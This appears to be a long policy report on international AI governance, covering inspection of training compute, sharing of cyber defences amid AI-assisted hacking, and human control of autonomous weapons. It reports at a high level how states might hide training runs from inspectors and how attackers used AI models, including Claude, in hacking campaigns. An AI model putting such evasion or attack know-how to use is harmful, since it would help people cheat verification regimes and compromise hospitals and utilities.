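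Other methods improve a model after its main training, or avoid the need for a large run. Ansari lists four loopholes in rules that count only the operations in a single run:

- A developer can give an existing model further training that stays below the limit.
- It can train a small model to imitate a larger one.
- It can train a model below the limit and then enlarge it.
- It can let a finished model think for longer before it answers.

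The draft's separate limit on further training narrows the first loophole. The last loophole is the hardest to close because it involves no training. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking for new training was much easier than checking what people do with existing models, and that those models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up work on superintelligence. The second point is weaker now that companies use their models for AI research. An agreement that ignores how people run models would leave out an important source of progress.

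### Inspection without espionage

Nearly all the information that would reassure an inspector would also be useful to a spy. Training code and data show how a company gets its results, a copy of the model is itself worth stealing, and the layout of a data centre could help someone sabotage it.

Scher and colleagues' draft protects developers' secrets unevenly. It would require the technical body to receive all the training code and data before any training run above 10²² operations. The body's staff could examine the data only under supervision, and inspectors couldn't take storage devices out of the building. But the body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could fairly say that its methods were being sent to the American government.

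The loss would be limited under that treaty, because permitted runs would be small and could use only approved methods. If an agreement set its limit near the frontier, the code inspectors saw might be the company's most valuable asset.

Military data centres are even harder to check. The draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and relies more on automatic monitoring there. That makes the treaty easier for military leaders to accept, but a country that wanted to cheat would know to put its chips at those sites.

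One partial answer from arms control is to measure from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. At a data centre, inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter. Scher and colleagues think this would provide clues but not enough assurance.

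*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a more ambitious approach that uses a neutral data centre. Both sides would first verify the centre, which could run calculations on data without exposing it. A developer could then send it encrypted records of a training run. The centre would repeat some of the work and tell the inspectors only whether the results matched the records.

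This would protect most commercial secrets if it worked, but both governments would have to trust the chips in the neutral centre. They could pick the chips at random from a large shipment and take some apart to inspect them. That is practical for a small centre, but much less so for the data centres it would check, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Some of these tools could also be abused. Whoever controls a device that lets inspectors switch off chips could use it to disrupt another country's hospitals and banks as well as its laboratories. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

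### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could check the AI work of data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warned the same month that a cheat could probably get round the technical devices until researchers made substantial progress. In April 2026 Ansari still found that the tools a treaty would need most were the least mature.

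These views are compatible, because the few years begin only when somebody funds the work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for secure chip monitoring and wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can partly compensate by giving inspectors more access until better devices exist. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend on inspecting data centres in person and switching off whatever inspectors couldn't check.

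Most trials so far have been small, and nobody was trying to evade detection. Clymer's software looked for undisguised data centres, and the programs that recognise AI training worked on clusters whose operators cooperated. Baker and colleagues want pilot schemes, followed by tests in which experts try to cheat.

The United States and China could run a verification pilot before they agree on any limit. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more AI risks (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, each government could open one ordinary data centre to the other's inspectors and train a small model there from published code and data. The inspectors would try to work out what the chips had done, including any extra run the hosts had deliberately hidden. Neither side would expose a model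 worth stealing, and both would learn how large a run their inspectors can miss.

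## Can states share cyber defences without helping attackers?

States can share software patches at little risk. Sharing details of an unpatched flaw, or an AI model that finds flaws, is much riskier because attackers can use either one as well as defenders can.

The best-known example began with a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used in spying for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's method of exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, hackers built the method into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

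### Why governments keep flaws secret

If a government tells a software maker about a flaw, the maker can repair it and everyone is safer, including the government's own citizens. But once the flaw is repaired, the government's spies can no longer use it to get into an adversary's network. American agencies weigh these interests in a formal review. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first.

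China, by contrast, has required companies since September 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a repair exists. Researchers may not share details of unpublished flaws with any foreigner except the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told an American foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers all over the world. This followed normal international practice, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

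AI makes secret software flaws less valuable, because other people are more likely to find them too. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered around 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, a given flaw has about an 11% chance of being found by somebody else within two years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the two-year chance would be 75%. A government that kept the flaw secret would then leave its own hospitals exposed to protect a secret that probably wouldn't last. AI could also help the government's spies find a replacement more cheaply. Both effects are reasons to disclose more, although a spy agency might instead use each flaw as heavily as possible before a rival finds it.

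### What AI has changed so far

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these skills separately in Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed Beijing in the spring.

The evidence is clearer for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that the model performed better than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

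It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But part of the rise may come from people searching harder, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. In curl, heavily checked free software for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

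Attackers have so far mostly used AI on old weaknesses. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because the software makes so many attempts, though future versions may be stealthier.

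A hospital that has left an old password in use gains little when states share secret warnings about newly discovered flaws. It needs money and staff to fix the problems it already knows about.

The evidence that AI was used in the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is weaker than the headlines suggest. The department, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected the attack on the evening of 26 November and took services offline, but payments continued (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack's "speed and nature" indicated the use of AI, and then that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature "suggested" AI (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled,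 Prime Minister says*). The government has not explained whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI because ordinary automated tools are also fast.

An older case is better documented. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, though some of the passwords it listed as obtained were invalid. Anthropic could reconstruct this because the model ran on its servers. If hackers download a model and run it themselves, the developer has no record of what they did with it.

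Defenders are also using AI on a large scale. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In early November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker can also fail often with little consequence, whereas a defence system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does harm itself.

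### From finding a flaw to calling the suspected state

Suppose a Canadian engineer uses an AI model to search for flaws in software that controls water pumps. A German company makes the software, and utilities in 40 countries use it.

Engineers have to check that each flaw a model reports is real, and a model that can build exploits can help them do this. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could test its own findings. Without such checks, a small company could receive hundreds of plausible reports and miss the serious one.

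The engineer then tells the German company privately. By convention, many researchers give a maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. AI makes that period harder to set. If attackers have similar models, 90 days may be too long to leave the pumps exposed, but a company with hundreds of new reports may need more time.

Other governments would like a warning of a software flaw before the fix is ready, but each extra recipient could leak the warning or use it to attack. Microsoft, for example, ran a programme that gave security companies, including Chinese ones, early details of flaws so that they could prepare defences. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through Microsoft's SharePoint software, and the company investigated whether the programme had leaked. It then stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require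 them to report flaws to the government. Nobody has publicly proved a leak, but China's reporting rule still made sharing look dangerous.

Governments can reduce this risk by sharing advice without describing the flaw. Canada could tell the other countries to disconnect that brand of pump from the internet for two weeks. An attacker who read the warning would know which product to examine but would still have to find the flaw.

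Once the German company publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. Everyone who hasn't installed the repair is then in more danger. If half of the remaining utilities install it each week, a quarter are still exposed after two weeks and about 6% after four. A model that builds exploits quickly is most dangerous in this period, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in that skill. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave the same reason for urging faster repairs. But a utility can't always stop its pumps to install a repair.

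If somebody attacks the pumps anyway, governments will want to know who did it. The American and British governments took until late 2017 to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. AI could make attribution harder, because investigators identify hackers partly by their habits and favourite tools. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same AI hacking tool, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. Finding it on a network therefore doesn't identify the attacker. Britain has not named a suspect in the attack on its pensions department. A government that does identify the attacker may be unable to share its proof without revealing how it spies.

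Finally, someone has to call the suspected state, which can be useful even without proof. Canada could ask the other government to stop traffic from a particular server, which that government could do without admitting anything. Canada would also learn something if the government refused or the attack continued. The US–China channel for AI incidents could carry such calls, but most other pairs of states have no such channel.

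### What already exists for this

Several international arrangements cover parts of this sequence. Diplomats designed most of them before AI could do much hacking.

| | What it offers | Main weakness | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN norms and Global Mechanism** | Shared expectations, a contact directory and permanent talks | Voluntary norms, and any state can block a decision | States discussed it as a threat in July 2026 |
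| **Budapest Convention** | Common definitions of computer crime and police contacts at all hours | China, Russia and India are outside | The text doesn't name it, but covers crimes committed with it |
| **UN Convention against Cybercrime** | Similar cooperation, open to every state | Needs 40 ratifications to take effect | As for the Budapest Convention |
| **Links between response teams** | Fast technical warnings | Depend on trust, which political disputes can end | The Five Eyes agencies issued a joint warning in June 2026 |
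| **Pall Mall Process** | A voluntary code on commercial hacking tools | Covers few states, and works mainly on companies that sell tools | Its 2025 code has no section on it |

The UN's 11 voluntary cyber norms date from 2015 and include one against targeting critical civilian infrastructure (ICT4Peace, 2026). Under others, states should encourage the reporting of security flaws, share remedies and avoid harming each other's emergency response teams. According to a text in the Cyber Policy Portal, states broadly agreed in earlier UN talks that such measures should stay technology-neutral. A state that attacks a power grid with AI would therefore break the same norm as one that uses human hackers.

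The norms have a poor record of restraining states that want to attack. A Russian expert helped write the 2015 text. That December, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, an attack American prosecutors later blamed on Russian military intelligence. Supporters can reply that a norm, like a ban on murder, gives other governments an agreed basis for complaint even when it is broken, but a complaint matters only if somebody acts on it.

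The UN's new Global Mechanism gives states a permanent place to discuss these norms. At its first substantive session, in July 2026, delegations described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. One of the Mechanism's two working groups will consider how new technology threatens critical infrastructure, with Australia and Egypt leading the discussion. The other deals with building countries' capacity. Both are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

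States also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance, but the UN's Dialogue on AI covers only non-military uses. Neither body will discuss how armed forces and spy agencies use frontier models to hack if each leaves the subject to the other. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, chairs the Mechanism and co-chairs the Dialogue, so she is well placed to notice the gap.

The Mechanism also excludes many organisations with relevant expertise. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the 50 run networks or research threats. The working groups may still hear from outside experts, but states disagree about which ones.

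States still disagree about whether to write binding rules. The Russian delegation asked in July for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments would rather apply existing norms. Russia also wanted to improve the directory that tells each state whom to call in another, while the European Union asked for early use of existing confidence-building measures, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. EU Cyber Direct considers a directory that works in a crisis one of the Mechanism's most plausible early results. It would help with both the warning and the final call in the pump example, and states could set it up without revealing any flaws.

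The two cybercrime treaties do more for police than for engineers. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, and about 80 states have joined. Each must outlaw intentional hacking and run a 24-hour contact point, so that police can ask another country to preserve computer records before somebody deletes them. The UN treaty offers much the same to a wider group of states. China, Russia, Britain and the EU signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups objected that governments could use it to demand evidence against critics, and technology companies feared that it would expose honest security researchers to prosecution.

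Both treaties already cover a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a bank, even without provisions specific to AI. They are hard to apply when an agent enters an outside system during a test, because prosecutors may find nobody who intended the intrusion. They are also of little use against a hostile state, because its police won't investigate its own spies.

National response teams can share warnings faster than diplomats because their engineers don't have to negotiate a text. Many belong to FIRST, a global association of such teams, and China's team has held regular meetings with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts. Politics can break these links too, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The Five Eyes call their partnership "deep and transparent", but they have shared intelligence for decades, so other states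 would find their example hard to copy.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to restrain the trade in commercial hacking tools such as spyware. In a code agreed in 2025, more than 20 states promised to use such tools lawfully, supervise their use and choose suppliers carefully. China and Russia do not support the code, and neither does Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based. The code gives governments a way to put pressure on companies that depend on state customers or export licences. That pressure doesn't keep attackers from getting the tools the NCSC described in November, because they don't have to buy them from such a company. Britain and France could extend the process to people who illegally resell access to AI models, because police can close their businesses.

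### Who should get the strongest models?

Anthropic tried to help defenders first. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limited to a few major technology companies. Participants included Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, all of them American. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

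Mozilla's repairs reached all Firefox users, including, for example, a clinic in Nairobi. But if a local company had written the clinic's patient database, nobody with access to the model had a reason to search that database for flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, but most governments, including China's, had no access. Beijing's fear that American companies would keep such tools to themselves had some basis. Glasswing's participants were learning about unrepaired flaws in software that Chinese hospitals and banks also use, and Chinese officials had no way to check whether the NSA learned of any of those flaws before they were fixed. American officials have the same worry about China's 48-hour rule. When America later imposed an embargo on foreign access to Anthropic's models, its allies became distrustful too.

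A government left out of a selective-access scheme can build its own model, buy one elsewhere or ask for repairs. The first two choices put more hacking models into circulation. Anthropic could not have avoided this drawback just by choosing its partners better, because Washington would not have accepted a list that included the Chinese government.

The advantage is also short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the best models would generally match it by about November. The Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite companies' efforts to restrict them, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Seven months is enough time to patch a browser, but many utilities and hospitals take longer to replace old equipment.

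The Beijing laboratory Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so this undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the skill probably came from general ability at programming and long tasks, which no developer wants to remove.

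Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. The clinic's software supplier in Nairobi can now download a capable model and search its own code for flaws without asking an American company or the US government. A criminal gang can also download the model, and could train it on the missing material.

| | Project Glasswing | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use the model** | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Anyone with enough computing power |
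| **What limits misuse** | Anthropic can monitor users and cut them off | The model learned less about attacks |
| **Main risk** | Excluded states feel threatened and build their own | Attackers restore what Moonshot left out |

Removing attack knowledge from a model may also weaken defence. A model that can't build an exploit is worse at proving a flaw is real, so engineers spend more time on false alarms. If a developer removed much more of this knowledge than Moonshot did, defenders might not want the model any more than attackers would.

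Governments can combine these approaches for some purposes. A developer could keep its strongest model on its own servers and offer to scan another country's software, then send back a list of flaws and suggested repairs. But the country would have to show its code to a foreign company, which would then know about weaknesses in the country's tax system or power grid. Few governments would accept that from a rival, and after the American restrictions some allies might refuse too.

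Free software avoids much of this difficulty because its code is already public. Linux runs on servers in both China and the United States. An American laboratory could search it for flaws with a restricted model, report them privately to the maintainers and publish the repairs. Chinese laboratories could do the same if their government exempted these reports from the 48-hour rule or promised not to use them. Each side could check the other's repairs, and neither would have to hand over its models or secrets.

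## Can human control of weapons become a common rule?

Governments agree on the phrase "human control" but disagree about what a person must know, decide and be able to stop for it to apply. The states with the most advanced weapons would rather set those requirements themselves.

### Weapons, target lists and nuclear command

AI enters military decisions at different points, so a rule that works at one of them may be useless at another.

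An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Nobody approves the particular radar, so the people who launch the Harpy have to judge beforehand what it could hit. They control it mainly by limiting the type of target, the area and the time.

Software that recommends targets leaves the attack to people. It searches images and intercepted messages to produce a list of targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. The American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The danger is that an officer will approve whatever the software recommends.

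A rule that reserves only the nuclear launch order for people would not stop AI from influencing the decision, because AI might analyse the warnings that a president relies on. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If software had combined the satellite data with other sources and given a 95% probability of a real attack, he might have found it harder to disagree.

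The main talks cover only the first of these uses. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which excludes nuclear weapons. The talks focus on weapons that attack without a person's approval, so they also mostly exclude lists that an officer approves in a hurry.

### What can an officer check in 36 seconds?

The British group Article 36 put forward "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Red Cross and many governments now use the phrase, but it has no agreed definition. Supporters generally want a person who understands how the weapon behaves, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can step in in time. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it, for example by holding fire when a school bus drives up. The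 result must also be traceable to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in a directive it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. But the directive does not require anyone to approve each target, because the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

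Suppose an officer receives 100 suggested targets in an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The officer can read a summary, look at an image and compare the location with a list of hospitals, but doesn't have time to find out why the software linked a particular phone to a fighter, or to watch a house to see who else lives there.

If the officer has nothing else to go on, this approval is not meaningful human control. It might be if the targets were 100 radar stations that analysts had checked in the previous week. The American standard could allow the approval in both cases. A commander could say that people had exercised their judgement earlier, when they tested the software, trained the officer and set a limit on civilian deaths. That may be true, but the standard gives an outsider little basis for disputing it.

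Numbers would be more useful than either phrase. Suppose an officer reviews 100 targets an hour and the software is wrong about one in ten. If the officer catches half of the mistakes, five wrong targets are still approved every hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can check only 12 targets an hour, so 100 would need nine officers. A government could write that staffing requirement into its orders, and an auditor could compare the orders with the staff list.

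Such a pace is realistic. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Iran figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but many officers may have worked at once, so it doesn't show how long each one spent on a target.

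Requiring a minimum time for human review before every attack would be a mistake, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Approval given that quickly also offers little protection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile, and its crew believed the computer. When time is that short, careful testing and a narrow range of permitted targets are better protection. Before a planned strike on a house, there is usually time to check the target properly.

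The American standard may become looser. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing Western reports of an internal document, said that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a possible move from actions that people initiate to actions that AI initiates under human control. If that is accurate, an officer could count as "in control" just by being able to cancel an attack. At 100 attacks an hour, any attack the officer had no time to examine would go ahead.

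Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one in the American debate can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What Washington and Moscow took out in September

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states were willing to negotiate from that draft by 4 September 2026. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

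All 128 accepted a final version that weekend. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text is not binding, but diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than ten years, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

They had paid for it with several safeguards. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after officials had switched off the UN's cameras and asked outside observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, and smaller ones struggled to keep up. IANS lists what they removed, drawing on the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch:

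- Autonomous weapons should work in a predictable and reliable way.
- People should review targets identified by AI before an attack.
- Users should take ethical considerations into account.
- It should be possible to explain how a system reached its decision and trace who was responsible.
- The rules should extend to how companies and armies design and develop the weapons.

The text also now refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas it previously referred to international law in general. This weakens its connection with human rights law, which restricts what police may do with the same technology.

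The second deletion matters most for the officer with 100 targets, because the deleted words would have brought target-recommending software into the text, even without saying how thorough the review had to be. Predictability matters more for a weapon like the Harpy, because a commander can't set sensible limits on a weapon whose behaviour is unknown. The final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for obeying the law, and restricts systems that can't operate within it.

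Xinhua pointed out that the Pentagon's own directive contains several provisions like the ones American diplomats deleted. But in June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. The diplomats may have wanted to avoid promising other countries more than the new version would require of American forces.

### The Review Conference in November

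The states that wanted a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, hoped to get a mandate to negotiate one at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November. They had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol, which is a binding addition to the convention. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

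Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates talked through the final night and finished early on Saturday 21 November.

States gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). States will not decide until the drafting is over whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so the treaty's supporters have the two-year schedule Schialer sought without a commitment to the protocol he wanted.

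The number of those supporters depends on how support is defined. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument at the conference. The headline of the coalition's page, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, omits "open to". Automated Decision Research counts 130, but its total includes every state that has expressed general support since its monitoring began. On either count, supporters are a large majority, but a majority is not enough in a forum that decides by consensus.

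Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Swiss argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the technology was "racing ahead".

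The new mandate improves on the 2023 one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not merely its elements. But leaving the legal form until last will make the drafting harder. A government might accept strict wording in a voluntary guideline but refuse it in a treaty. If it doesn't know which one it is drafting, it will probably assume it is a treaty and weaken every sentence, which the United States and Russia have shown they can do in a day.

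### Is existing law enough?

At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said humanitarian concerns should be balanced against states' defence interests.

The Russian argument is partly correct. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must already distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who releases armed drones over a crowded market, knowing that they can't tell soldiers from shoppers, breaks existing law. Opponents of a ban can also argue that a well-tested system might kill fewer civilians than a frightened young soldier with a rifle.

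The states that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Whether an attack is excessive depends on who is nearby at the time. If a drone searches for two hours before it strikes, the commander's judgement may be two hours out of date. The law sets no limit on that delay or on the size of the area the drone may search, so two competent military lawyers could give opposite advice. A specific rule would at least give them a common starting point.

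States have written such a rule before. In 1995, the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before the weapon had spread. They did so although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The protocol has no inspectors, but armies have not taken up blinding lasers on any scale.

However, armies had little need for blinding lasers. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones, and a drone is far more useful if it can finish its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the memo set deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. By 2028, governments will have more weapons, budgets and careers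 to protect from a strict rule. States also leave weapons treaties when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions

On 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

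The first half of that account covers "any" military decision, but the second covers only "major" actions. Later in the interview Bessent again referred only to a "major military operation", so the narrower version is probably the safer reading. He didn't define "major". Invading an island would surely qualify, but a single drone strike on a truck probably wouldn't, even though a war can consist of thousands of such strikes.

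"Involved" is an even weaker standard than "in control". If a president orders an air campaign and software then picks every target, a human was involved in launching the operation. The officer with 36 seconds was also involved. The understanding, as Bessent described it, would allow nearly everything that the treaty's supporters in Geneva want to restrict.

In Shenzhen, Xi spoke more broadly in public, calling for AI to remain under human control without singling out military operations. That is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm his wording, and in September the two governments had published different versions of the same deal. China's diplomats have also defined the problem very narrowly. Their 2022 paper for the CCW described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any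 army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

Xi's earlier agreement with Joe Biden is more precise than his agreement with Trump. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision covered** | Using nuclear weapons | "Major" military actions |
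| **What people must do** | Keep control | Be "involved" |
| **Evidence of the wording** | Statements by both governments | Bessent's interview |
| **Means of checking** | None | None described |

The Lima statement also has gaps, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that lead to it, such as those Petrov had to judge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise of human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision. American officials urged China and Russia to make the same promise, but in Lima China accepted only the narrower one.

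The Lima statement is the more credible of the two, even though neither side can check that the other is complying. No leader wants a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without human approval, so each government would have good reason to keep the promise even if the other had never made it. The same isn't true of a drone squadron, where giving up autonomy could mean losing a battle. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out in its headline that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami, they could make it more useful by publishing a one-sentence definition of "major" actions in English and Chinese.

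### Military summits and votes in New York

Outside the CCW, other governments have tried to agree on how to use military AI responsibly. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which cover all military uses of AI, including software that recommends targets.

Support for the texts produced at international summits on military AI has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, which asked for human responsibility over AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the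 Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. Ukraine's endorsement shows that a country fighting for its survival with drones can still accept voluntary rules about them.

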